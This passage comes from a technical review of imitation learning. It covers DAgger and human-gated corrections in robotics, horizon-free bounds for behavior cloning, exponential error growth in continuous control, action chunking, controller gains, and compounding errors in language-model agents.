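Labeling is harder for people than for the program that supplied the labels in Mario. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. The drone followed its own policy while a pilot supplied labels by moving a joystick that did not control it. Without feedback, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and reacted late to sudden swerves, so those labels were matched to the wrong moments. The team drew a line on the camera image to show where each command would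 have sent the drone, and let the pilot label a replay at a third of the speed. After three rounds on an indoor course with fake trees, the pilot no longer had to step in.

DAgger also requires a partly trained policy to fly the drone, and a crash would end data collection. The pilot could take over or force a landing to prevent one. The dataset would then lack the most dangerous situations, and DAgger's guarantee would hold only if the learner could find a policy that stayed inside the safe region. An accounts office could let its agent practice on a copy of its system, as long as the copy behaves like the real one.

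Laskey and colleagues measured how much poor labels can hurt a policy. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then trained one policy by adding 40 more demonstrations and another by adding 40 of the robot's own attempts, which the student corrected afterwards on a half-speed video. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and those trained with corrections about 40 percent. When five of the students labeled runs they had controlled themselves, the correlation between their labels and their original controls was only 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. The robot's attempts also took it to awkward positions that required more complicated moves, which were harder to learn.

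DAgger's advantage also depended on the type of model. In 100 simulated grid worlds with a flawless simulated supervisor, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger did much better than behavior cloning when the learner was a linear model that could not represent the supervisor's policy. With deep decision trees, which could represent it, the two methods improved at the same rate.

### Taking over instead of labeling

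In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a person watches the learner work, takes over when it gets into trouble, steers back to safety without interruption, and then returns control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset as labels. DAgger's proof relies on labels from all the situations the learner reaches, so it does not carry over directly. If the person fails to notice a mistake, such as a plausible but wrong bank account, the dataset gets no correction for it.

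Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded driver actions, and each of five further rounds added up to 2,000 more. In simulation, ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner took a larger share of the control. The team suspects that the driver's labels got worse because the steering felt delayed. On a real car with simulated obstacles, behavior cloning collided once and left the road six times, DAgger collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the real-car test included too little driving to support statistical conclusions.

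Robotics groups have since produced stronger evidence. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with extra demonstrations in *I3L*, on eight tasks ranging from hanging up a mug to packing books. Starting from the same base policy, they added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with human corrections. They collected the corrected runs in four rounds and retrained the policy between rounds. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without help.

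| Task | Base policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing strawberries (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Opening a fridge, picking up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Making microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

Most of the advantage came from the corrections themselves, and less from repeating the cycle. On the two simulated tasks, a single batch of 100 corrected runs raised success to 89.2 and 80.0 percent, and spreading the same number over four rounds added 3.6 and 10 percentage points. Operators spent 72 percent less time in control in the fourth round than in the first, but they still had to watch throughout, and Ai and colleagues did not measure that time. Each real-world figure is based on only 25 attempts.

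Other groups report similar gains. In *Recova* (2026), retraining on corrections raised average success from 23.8 to 77.5 percent. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), two rounds of corrections raised average progress across a box-folding task and a jacket-hanging task from 6.8 to 79.8 percent.

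The groups disagree about which data from corrected runs to keep for training. *Pixel-UMI* reports better results from training on whole corrected runs than on the human segments alone, which reached 69.8 percent. When Ai and colleagues kept everything, the strawberry policy succeeded only 10.8 percent of the time, probably because it was also learning from its own poor moves. Ai and colleagues began from policies that rarely worked, such as the breakfast bowl policy. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) advises waiting until the base policy succeeds at least 10 to 20 percent of the time, but that advice is for a method that leaves the base policy unchanged and learns an adjustment to add to it.

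The handover from robot to human operator can corrupt the data. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, work with robot hands that have 20 joints each. When an operator takes over, their hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's, so the robot's hand jerks to match it, and the recording shows that movement instead of a recovery. The paper's system rewinds the robot to a point before the failure, shows the operator both poses so that they can match them, and blends the commands over two seconds.

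Corrections also cannot give the learner information missing from its observations. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, ran three rounds of HG-DAgger on a simulated robot that screws a leg onto a table. The robot saw only its two latest camera frames. One of their scripted demonstrators relied on memory, for instance by pausing for a set number of steps or lining up the leg a set number of times. Its corrections fixed missed insertions, but the robot still lined up the leg repeatedly without ever inserting it. The robot could not tell from two frames how often it had already tried, and each correction contained the same pauses and repetitions.

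### The price of a label

HG-DAgger requires one expert to supervise each robot the whole time it runs (*Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, 2026). Some methods instead let the learner request help, which reduces the attention required from the expert but depends on the learner detecting when it needs help.

Whether corrections are worth their price depends on whether one counts whole runs or single labels. Foster and colleagues count runs that the demonstrator has labeled from start to finish, and prove that by this measure no interactive method can improve in general on behavior cloning with log loss. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels. In their variant of DAgger, the learner carries out a run, asks the demonstrator what to do in one randomly chosen situation from it, and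 updates immediately. They assume that the demonstrator is deterministic and that the learner's class contains the demonstrator's policy. With n such labels, their bound on how much worse the learner does than the demonstrator is proportional to uT/n. Spending the same money on recorded demonstrations gives a bound proportional to RT/(Cn), where R is the most that a whole run can be worth and C is the price of an interactive label relative to a recorded one.

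Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. In the invoice example, R is 1,000 and u is 2, so interaction would keep its advantage even if a label from the clerk on the agent's own work cost a hundred times as much as a recorded action. If a mistake can't be repaired, u is as large as R, and interaction has no advantage even when both kinds of label cost the same. In four simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps each, Li and Zhang's variant matched or beat behavior cloning on several of them, using half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

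## Can training on recorded demonstrations alone avoid the growth?

A developer often has the clerk's recordings but cannot ask the clerk anything further. A clone trained on them can still avoid losses that grow with the horizon if its policy class contains the clerk's policy, it uses the same rule at every step, and the total value of a run stays fixed as the horizon grows. If any of these conditions fails, some of the growth returns.

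### Small tasks with a separate rule for every step

Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite set S of situations, where the right action in a situation may change from one step to the next. Behavior cloning then works like a lookup table. If the recordings include a situation at a given step, the agent copies the demonstrator's action, and otherwise it guesses. Its error rate is at most the probability of encountering a situation at a step where the recordings don't include it.

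If a situation arises at a given step in a fraction p of the clerk's runs, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the error rate. This product never exceeds about 0.37/N, because the recordings almost always include common situations and very rare ones add little error. The error rate over all |S| situations is therefore at most about 0.37|S|/N, and by the T²ε bound the loss is at most of order |S|T²/N. In an office with 50 kinds of situation, 100 steps per run and 10,000 recordings, the loss is at most about 18 spoiled entries per run.

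No method can beat this order in the worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han et al., 2021) explains why it is quadratic in T. If the learner cannot undo a mistake, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about |S|t/N, and adding up the resulting losses over all T steps gives the factor of T².

Part of the difficulty is that the developer doesn't know where actions lead. An office could remove that part by giving the developer an exact copy of its software. The developer could then work out which keys lead back to the right record, even if no recording shows the clerk backing out of a wrong one. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues designed MIMIC-MD, which copies the demonstrator wherever the recordings show what to do and chooses its remaining actions so that its runs resemble the demonstrator's as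 closely as possible. Its loss is at most of order |S|T^1.5/N. For a 1,000-step task, that bound is about 32 times lower than |S|T²/N, ignoring constants.

The 2021 paper proves that the power 1.5 is the best possible once a task has three or more situations. It also shows that knowing the demonstrator's policy is the best one available can help. With known dynamics, three situations and a reward only at the end, a method that uses this knowledge loses only about 1/N, however long the task. If the demonstrator may be suboptimal, no method can guarantee a loss as low as √T/N in the same setting. Few offices could promise that their clerk always makes the best choice, and the promise would not help in the worst case unless the developer also knew the dynamics.

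### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster and colleagues reached a more hopeful result without assuming any knowledge of the dynamics. They score runs by reward, so J(π) is now the expected total reward, and a clone's shortfall is J(π⋆) − J(π̂). R is again the most that a whole run can be worth. The developer picks a policy from a class Π of |Π| candidates by minimizing log loss on N recorded runs. The theorem assumes *realizability*, meaning that the class contains the demonstrator's policy, and a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given situation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

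J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

The horizon does not appear in the bound. The key step in the proof is that q, the chance that the agent and the clerk disagree at least once in a run, is the same whichever of them is doing the work.

To see this, consider any run made up entirely of the clerk's choices. When the agent works alone, the probability of this run is the chance that the screens appear as they do, multiplied by the probability the agent gives to the clerk's action at each step. Now suppose the clerk works while an assessor draws an action from the agent's policy at each screen, without carrying it out. The probability that the same run occurs and every drawn action matches the clerk's is the same product. Summing over all such runs shows that the chance of a run with no disagreement is equal in the two cases, and so is q.

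Covariate shift affects only what happens after the first disagreement, so it cannot change q, the fraction of runs that contain one. Recordings of the clerk therefore give an unbiased estimate of q, but not of the agent's per-step error in the situations it reaches itself. As in the proof of the T²ε bound, only runs with a disagreement can fall short, here by at most R each, so the average shortfall is at most Rq.

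It remains to show that training makes q small. This is easiest to see when every candidate policy is predictable. A candidate that departs from the clerk in more than a fraction x of runs agrees with all N recordings with probability at most (1 − x)^N, which is less than e^(−xN). The probability that at least one such candidate agrees with them all is therefore at most |Π|e^(−xN), which equals δ when x = ln(|Π|/δ)/N. Each recording counts as one example, however many steps it has. If candidates can act at random, training with log loss also makes q small, because the log losses over a run sum to minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent reproduces the whole run. The larger constant in the theorem covers this more general case.

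Suppose ln(2|Π|/δ) is 100, which allows for more than 10⁴¹ candidates at δ = 0.01, and N is 10,000. Then q is at most 0.08. If the office cares only whether each invoice ends up correctly filed, R is 1 and the shortfall is at most 0.08, however many steps an invoice takes. If each of 1,000 entries can earn a point, R is 1,000 and the shortfall can be as high as 80. The agent still departs from the clerk in at most 8 percent of runs, but each departure can now lose up to 1,000 points instead of 1.

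### Why the quadratic bound still holds

The T²ε bound matches the new one with R = T when each departing run contains a single disagreement, because ε is then q/T and T²ε equals Tq. T²ε grows with the square of the task length when ε stays fixed as the task gets longer. An agent that departs in at most 10 percent of 100-step runs would need a tenth of its error rate to stay within 10 percent over 1,000 steps. The longer runs also contain ten times as many labeled actions, which is enough extra data to reach the lower error rate if the same rule applies at every step.

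In the tasks that Rajaraman and colleagues studied, the extra data does not help, because the learner cannot infer anything about step 6 from what the clerk does at step 5. The number of candidate policies then grows with the horizon T. With 50 situations and two possible actions in each, there are 2⁵⁰ policies that use one rule throughout, and 2^(50T) that can use a separate rule at each step. The table gives Foster and colleagues' limit on the shortfall for 100,000 recordings and δ = 0.05.

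| Policy class | Most a run can earn | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| One rule for all steps | T | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| A separate rule for each step | 1 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| A separate rule for each step | T | 28 | 111 |

Only the last row grows with the square of the horizon T. One factor of T comes from the size of the policy class and the other from the range of the reward.

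Neural networks generally use the same weights at every step, which puts them closer to the first two rows. Foster and colleagues cloned networks that controlled a simulated two-legged walker (Walker2d) and played the Atari game Beamrider, varying the length of the runs while keeping the total reward on a fixed scale. For a given number of recorded runs, the clones' shortfall did not get worse as the horizon grew. In a language task, where the clone had to produce correctly nested strings of brackets, longer strings did make the shortfall worse. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, as measured by the size of the network's weights. Shared weights therefore do not keep ln|Π| constant if the longer task is also harder to describe. An invoice that takes ten times as many steps because it has ten times as many similar lines may need no larger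 policy class, but one that passes through several departments, each with its own rules, probably does.

The finite list of actions also matters. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes in its review of earlier results that training with log loss cannot reproduce a predictable demonstrator whose actions lie on a continuous scale.

### Demonstrators who vary

A clerk who sometimes queries a small discrepancy and sometimes lets it pass breaks the argument about q, because even a perfect copy would often disagree with the recorded action. Theorists then compare whole runs by Hellinger distance instead. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, set out the argument, which they take from Foster and colleagues. Training on log loss leaves a squared Hellinger distance of at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/N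 between the agent's runs and the clerk's, and the shortfall is at most R times the distance itself:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ R √(2 ln(|Π|/δ) / N)

The formula still doesn't include the horizon, but the limit now falls with the square root of the number of recordings. With the logarithm again at 100 and R = 1, the limit at 10,000 recordings is 0.14 for a clerk who varies, not much higher than the 0.08 for a predictable one. But reducing the limit to 0.01 takes two million recordings of the clerk who varies, compared with 80,000 of the predictable one.

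The rate is slower when the clerk's choices vary, because a single recording rarely rules out a candidate. If the clerk always approves, one recorded approval eliminates a candidate that would have queried the supplier. If the clerk queries 10 percent of small discrepancies and a candidate queries 11 percent, telling them apart takes thousands of recordings, and halving the gap quadruples the number. Foster and colleagues show that the limit is tighter when the clerk's varying choices have little effect on the outcome. This would cover a clerk who fills in two fields in no fixed order, but not one who sometimes skips a check.

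Rajaraman and colleagues avoid the slower rate only for the expected loss, which is averaged over all the sets of recordings that the developer might have collected. Their limit on this loss for a demonstrator who varies is |S|T² ln N/N, only a logarithmic factor worse than for one who does not. A learner that copies the frequencies in its recordings will query too often after some sets and too rarely after others, and these errors cancel on average. An assessor has to judge a single trained agent, for which the errors do not cancel.

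### When no candidate fits the demonstrator

Realizability is the hardest condition to defend when the demonstrators are human. For example, an agent that sees only the screen cannot represent the policy of a clerk who settles some cases by telephone. Held-out recordings do not easily show whether the condition holds, because the clerk's own variation and a poor fit both raise the log loss.

Training with log loss can select the worse candidate when none matches the demonstrator exactly. Suppose a developer has two candidates trained to imitate a predictable clerk on a task of 1,000 steps. Candidate A copies the clerk exactly, except that it cannot read one supplier's invoices, which make up one run in a thousand. In those runs it gives the clerk's action a probability of 0.01 at every step. Candidate B gives the clerk's action a probability of 0.996 at every step of every run. A's log loss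 is about 4,605 on an unreadable invoice and zero on the rest, or 4.6 per run on average. B's is 0.004 per step, or 4.0 per run. Training therefore selects B, which departs from the clerk in 98 percent of runs, although A departs in only 0.1 percent. With runs of 100 steps, training would still select B, but B would depart from the clerk in 33 percent of runs.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure this kind of damage by an *approximation factor*. It is the number by which the squared Hellinger distance of the trained policy from the demonstrator, over whole runs, can exceed that of the best candidate, once there are plenty of recordings. In the example it is about 865. They call training that minimizes a sum of step-by-step losses "next-token prediction", after the way developers train language models, and it includes behavior cloning. The factors they prove are:

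| Training method | Approximation factor |
|---|---|
| Log loss, in the worst case | No finite limit |
| Log loss, if no candidate gives an action less than 1/W of the demonstrator's probability | About T ln W |
| Log loss mixed with the demonstrator's own probabilities | About T, up to logarithms |
| Any step-by-step objective, in the worst case | At least of order T |
| The ρ-estimator, which compares whole runs | A constant |

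The factors of about T in the middle rows hold with a fixed probability. To raise that probability, the developer can train several clones on separate parts of the data and choose among them.

The shortfall depends on the distance rather than its square, so multiplying the squared distance by T multiplies the shortfall by √T. If the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.0001, its shortfall on a task with R = 1 is at most 0.01. Leaving constants aside, a policy trained on log loss for a 1,000-step task could have a shortfall of around 0.3. This growth with T is slower than quadratic, but more recordings do not remove it.

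The ρ-estimator avoids the growth by limiting how much any one recording can count. It compares candidates in pairs, and each recording contributes a score between −1 and 1 that depends on which candidate gives the whole run the higher probability. In the example, A gives the higher probability to 99.9 percent of the recordings, and its very poor fit to the one supplier cannot outweigh them. The method is impractical for a large class of candidates because the search has to compare each one with its strongest rival. It takes little compute for a handful of candidates, and Rohatgi and colleagues use it to make the final choice among the separately trained clones.

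They also give evidence that no fast method can match it in general. For a simple class of sequence models, they prove that any efficient algorithm with a factor that grows much more slowly than T would break a standard assumption in cryptography. The proof does not exclude a factor such as √T. For sequences built from only two distinct symbols, they show that training on blocks of K steps at a time lowers the factor to about T/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

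The lower bound for every step-by-step objective relies on an extreme construction, in which the best candidate's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2^(−T). For even a 50-step task, that is less than one part in 10¹⁵, too small for any assessor to worry about. The result for plain log loss does not have this weakness, because the growth appears at ordinary levels of misfit, as in the example with the two candidates.

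### When interaction still helps

Spencer and colleagues sort tasks into three regimes by whether the policy class can represent the demonstrator and how much of the task the recordings cover. In the easy regime, where they place the standard benchmarks, the class can represent the demonstrator and the error approaches zero with enough data. On seven simulated control tasks, with 25 recorded runs per task, clones nearly always scored within the demonstrator's margin of error. On Walker2d the clone averaged 5,349 points and the demonstrator 5,496. The clearest gap was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone averaged 3,353 and the demonstrator 4,186. They conclude that these tasks are too simple to show compounding errors. This also limits what we can conclude from Foster and colleagues' results on Walker2d, because their demonstrator was a trained network whose policy was presumably easy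 for another network to represent.

In the Goldilocks regime described by Spencer and colleagues, no candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly, but the demonstrator visits every situation at least occasionally. If the agent reaches no situation more than c times as often as the clerk does, its extra cost is at most the smaller of Tcuε and T²ε, where ε is the error on the clerk's situations and u is recoverability. With T = 1,000, c = 20, u = 2 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 40, compared with 1,000 from T²ε alone. Spencer and colleagues also show how to remove c from the limit without consulting the clerk again. The developer runs the agent in a simulator, estimates how much more often it reaches each situation than the clerk did, and gives the matching recordings more weight in training. If that estimate is accurate and the weighted error is still 0.001, the limit falls to 2.

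Reweighting the recordings cannot help when they contain no examples of the situations the agent reaches. This happens in the hard regime, where no policy in the class fits the demonstrator and the agent can reach situations the demonstrator never visits. Spencer and colleagues hold that growth with the square of the horizon is unavoidable in this regime unless someone can query the demonstrator. An invoice agent is in this regime if it sees less than the clerk and can open records the clerk would never open. DAgger reduces the growth to uTε, but the policy still won't fit the demonstrator if none in the class can. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a lower bound for step-by-step objectives that also covers some interactive methods, including forward training, and they leave open whether other forms of interaction can avoid it.

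Interaction can also help when the policy class fits the demonstrator, if the developer counts individual labels, as Li and Zhang do. Their hybrid method uses both recordings and corrections. It first discards every candidate policy that contradicts the recordings, then asks the demonstrator to label situations from the learner's own runs. They prove that it does not do much worse than either source of data alone, and construct a task in which it needs far fewer labels than either.

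Noisy labels are another case. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for on-policy distillation, in which a learner trains on a teacher's feedback about the learner's own runs, when that feedback contains errors. The guarantee for its method, NAIL, includes a term proportional to T ln|Π|/N, so a longer task still requires more data. Under an extra condition, the paper removes the horizon T from the bound, which then grows with the number of candidate policies instead of its logarithm. For the office with 50 situations and two actions in each, that changes a factor of about 35 to about 10¹⁵.

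## Why can errors grow exponentially in robots and other continuous systems?

An invoice agent chooses from a list of actions, so it can do exactly what the clerk did. A robot arm's actions are numbers, and an imitator that sets a joint to 30.001 degrees when the demonstrator chose 30 has not matched the action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how much this matters. Suppose a learner has to reproduce a curve from n exact points on it. Its average distance from the curve can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case it will still miss the exact value at practically every new point, however large n is.

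The guarantees for recorded demonstrations depend on the imitator matching the expert's actions exactly. If the imitator's action always differs slightly, the per-step error ε is 1, and the T²ε bound allows the maximum cost at every step. Foster and colleagues' bound is also uninformative, because every run then contains a disagreement. A developer can round the actions to make exact matches possible again, but rounding adds a small error, which can also grow. In continuous systems, it makes more sense to measure error as a distance and study how a small distance changes over a run.

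### A small error over a hundred steps

Imagine a machine that should stay on a line. Its distance from the line is x, and at each step this distance grows by a tenth unless the policy applies a correction u:

x_(t+1) = 1.1 x_t + u_t

The demonstrator uses u = −1.1x, which returns the machine to the line in one step. But every demonstration starts on the line and stays there, so the recordings contain only x = 0 and u = 0, and an imitator that never corrects matches them perfectly. If an error then puts the machine 0.001 off the line, the distance grows to 0.0026 after ten steps, 0.12 after 50 and about 14 after 100.

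The factor of 1.1 depends on the policy as well as the machine, so a policy that corrected by −0.2x would lower it to 0.9. The table shows how differently errors accumulate depending on whether this factor is above or below 1.

| Factor per step | Distance 100 steps after a single error of 0.001 | Distance after 100 steps with a new error of 0.001 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00000003 | 0.01 |
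| 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 13.8 | 138 |

Steering back toward the line requires knowing which way the machine will respond. Simchowitz and colleagues discuss a version in which the multiplier is either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner does not know which. If the policy's correction is u = kx, the combined factor is either k + 1.1 or k − 1.1. Whatever k is, at least one of these has a size of 1.1 or more.

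### Why stable systems are not safe either

The machine above is unstable because its distance from the line grows when nobody acts. Many systems settle down by themselves, as a pendulum with friction does. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even in such systems. In their setting, the demonstrator is deterministic, and both the demonstrator's policy and the system respond smoothly to small changes. The effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator is in control. The learner receives n recorded runs and does not know how the system responds to actions.

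Under these conditions, there is a family of tasks in which a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's situations to a small ε_n. But when the learner's policy runs the system for T steps, its extra cost on at least one of these tasks is at least of order 1.05^T × ε_n, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every method that learns only from recordings, even if it knows the cost function, as long as the final policy is "simple", meaning that it responds smoothly to the current situation, ignores history, and adds the same randomness, if any, in every situation.

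The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. With one setting of the paper's parameter, they are:

- System A: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v
- System B: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u and y′ = 0.2y + v

Here u and v are the policy's actions, and a prime marks the value at the next step. System A is stable without any control because a positive x pushes y down, and the negative y then pulls x back. In the recordings, x is zero when the demonstrator works in this part of the system, and the demonstrator chooses u = −0.6y to cancel the effect of y. An imitator that copies this choice also removes the pull that kept system A stable.

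The recordings do not show how the demonstrator would respond to a deviation x, which is −1.4x in system A and +0.9x in system B. If the imitator responds with ax, the deviation is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. The best compromise is a = −0.25, but the deviation still grows in size by 15% per step in both systems, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

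Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on this construction. As ordinary behavior cloning continued, its loss on held-out recordings fell, but the policy got worse at controlling the system. Over long runs, random actions kept the system closer to its target than any of the trained policies did.

### Policies and data that avoid the growth

A policy can avoid the lower bound by giving up one of the properties that make it simple. For the machine with an unknown sign, Simchowitz and colleagues suggest applying −1.1x at one step and +1.1x at the next. One of the two corrections is right, so an error of 0.001 grows to at most 0.0022 before it disappears. A policy could also choose between the two corrections at random. The chance that the machine is still off the line then halves at every step and is about one in 1,000 after ten steps, but in that case the distance has grown to 2.7.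 Both policies are illustrations rather than practical designs. If the system is unstable and has enough dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can grow as 2^T for every policy learned from the recordings alone.

The remaining remedy is to change the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues show that behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrator's runs are spread widely enough. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) create some of this spread by adding random noise to each of the demonstrator's actions before the system carries it out, but they record the action the demonstrator intended. The recordings then contain small deviations and the demonstrator's responses to them. Pomerleau's shifted camera images also added deviations to steering data,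 but Pomerleau had to calculate the responses.

Noise in the demonstrated actions helps because a policy's errors also enter the system through its actions. The noise pushes the system in the same directions as those errors would, and furthest where errors would grow fastest. About half the runs should have no noise, since a learner trained only on disturbed runs would not learn the normal path accurately. With this mix, if the system and the policies are smooth enough, the squared deviation over a run is at most proportional to T times the squared error on the recordings. On two simulated robots, one batch of noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger's repeated rounds, but policies trained on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones performed very badly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate noise may be undesirable on a highly dexterous robot.

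### The dispute over action chunking

Most modern robot policies use *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before reacting to a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a system is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, the bound no longer depends on the horizon. The policy does not react during a chunk, so the system's own stability can shrink any deviation. If deviations shrink by a fifth at each step, about a tenth of the original deviation remains after ten steps. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity.

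Their experiments support this account. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised success sharply, while predicting many actions and using only the first was much less effective. On a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking made performance far worse. Robot arms are often stable enough for chunking because a built-in controller holds them to a target position.

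Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, argue that much of the benefit comes from acting on older observations, which have accumulated less error. They compare chunking with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what it observed k steps earlier. They assume that the system never magnifies a deviation, and that the error in a policy's action is no larger than the error in its observation. If the policy reacts to the current observation at every step, each action can add a deviation as large as the existing one, so the total can double every step and grow by a factor of 2^T over T steps. If it commits to k actions after an observation that is off by δ, each action adds at most δ, so the deviation is at most (k + 1)δ at the end of the chunk. Over T steps, the growth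 is then at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k).

With T = 100 and k = 10, this is about 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰. Both numbers are far above the largest possible loss in a run, so they are useful for ranking the methods but not for predicting actual losses. The paper proves the same upper bound for delayed policies, and a matching lower bound for chunking. Zhang and colleagues obtain a bound that doesn't depend on T because they assume that deviations fade during a chunk, whereas Lazzati and colleagues let them persist.

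On simulated robot arms, a fixed delay did as well as chunking on some tasks but not on others. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best chunk length or delay for each method.

| Tasks | Reacting at every step | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
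| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

In the last column, the policy acts on a randomly chosen recent observation at each step. Lazzati and colleagues think this works because the policy has learned to predict each action from several earlier observations, and combining those predictions cancels some of their errors. On three tasks with a real arm, random delay matched or beat chunking, while a fixed delay gave only part of the gain. But delay could not replace chunking when the robot received 50 to 60 commands per second.

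Human habits also explain part of the benefit of chunking, but not all of it. People pause before pulling a drawer open, for example, and a policy given only the current image has no record of how long it has already waited. But Zhang and colleagues also found large gains from chunking when the demonstrator was a program that reacted only to the current state. The two groups disagree about whether the robot must commit to a sequence, but in both sets of experiments on robot arms, policies that reacted to the newest observation at every step performed worst.

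### Controller gains and misleading validation loss

The built-in controller also determines how much a wrong action moves the robot. A policy typically outputs a target position, and the controller pulls the joint toward it like a spring with a damper:

force = K_p × (target − position) − K_d × velocity

The two constants are the controller's *gains*. A high K_p makes the spring stiff, so an error in the target produces a large force. A high K_d damps the resulting motion.

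In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) cloned demonstrations under many combinations of controller gains. They kept the demonstrated motions nearly identical and recalculated the targets that would produce them under each controller. Policies for soft, heavily damped controllers succeeded more often, even though they had higher loss on held-out recordings. Their loss was higher because soft controllers need targets further from the joint's current position, which are harder to predict. Bronars and colleagues separately replayed fixed action sequences with random errors as large as the policies' own. The soft controllers mostly still succeeded, while the stiff ones failed completely. Soft, heavily damped gains also did best on a real arm, with 100 new demonstrations for each of four gain settings.

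*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) models a single joint with random target errors of intensity σ². The variance of the joint's position settles at σ²K_p/(2K_d), where K_p is the stiffness and K_d is the damping. Doubling the stiffness and halving the damping therefore quadruples the variance, with no change in the policy's errors. Seo then trained policies to pick up a can with a simulated arm, and counted a run as a failure if the joints strayed too far from the demonstrator's path.

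| Controller | Loss on held-out recordings | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, heavily damped | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, lightly damped | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 0.270 | 89.3% |

A standard that accepted only robots with a loss below 0.3 would approve the one that failed in 89 percent of runs and reject the one that never failed. The four losses are not strictly comparable because each controller needs different targets, but an assessor comparing robots from different manufacturers would have the same problem.

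Loss can be misleading even when two policies are compared on the same system and targets. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) construct two policies for one linear system, and the policy with much lower loss in the situations the demonstrator encountered has much higher error when it runs on its own. That policy's mistakes lie in directions the demonstrator rarely moves in, so they hardly affect the loss, but the system's feedback amplifies them.

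Seo ranked the four arms correctly by also measuring how strongly each one magnified errors. After training, Seo slightly changed the policy's action in selected situations, recorded how far the arm strayed, and multiplied the square of this response by the policy's loss near its own runs. The result ranks the controllers but does not estimate the probability of failure, and both measurements require running the robot.

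## Do errors compound in language-model agents?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one after reading everything before it. Training it to predict recorded text is behavior cloning with one decision per token. The deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun popularized the argument that such a model must eventually go wrong. If each token has a probability e of leading the text away from every acceptable answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with length. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens to complete a task could then succeed at least half the time only if e were below about seven in a million.

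This is the calculation for a flawless run, with the assumption that a flawed run cannot succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for how often models solve math problems, with human solving time in place of n. According to the paper, the formula should not be taken literally, because real reasoning has more structure than a chain of steps that fails at random, and solving many of the problems depends on one correct insight.

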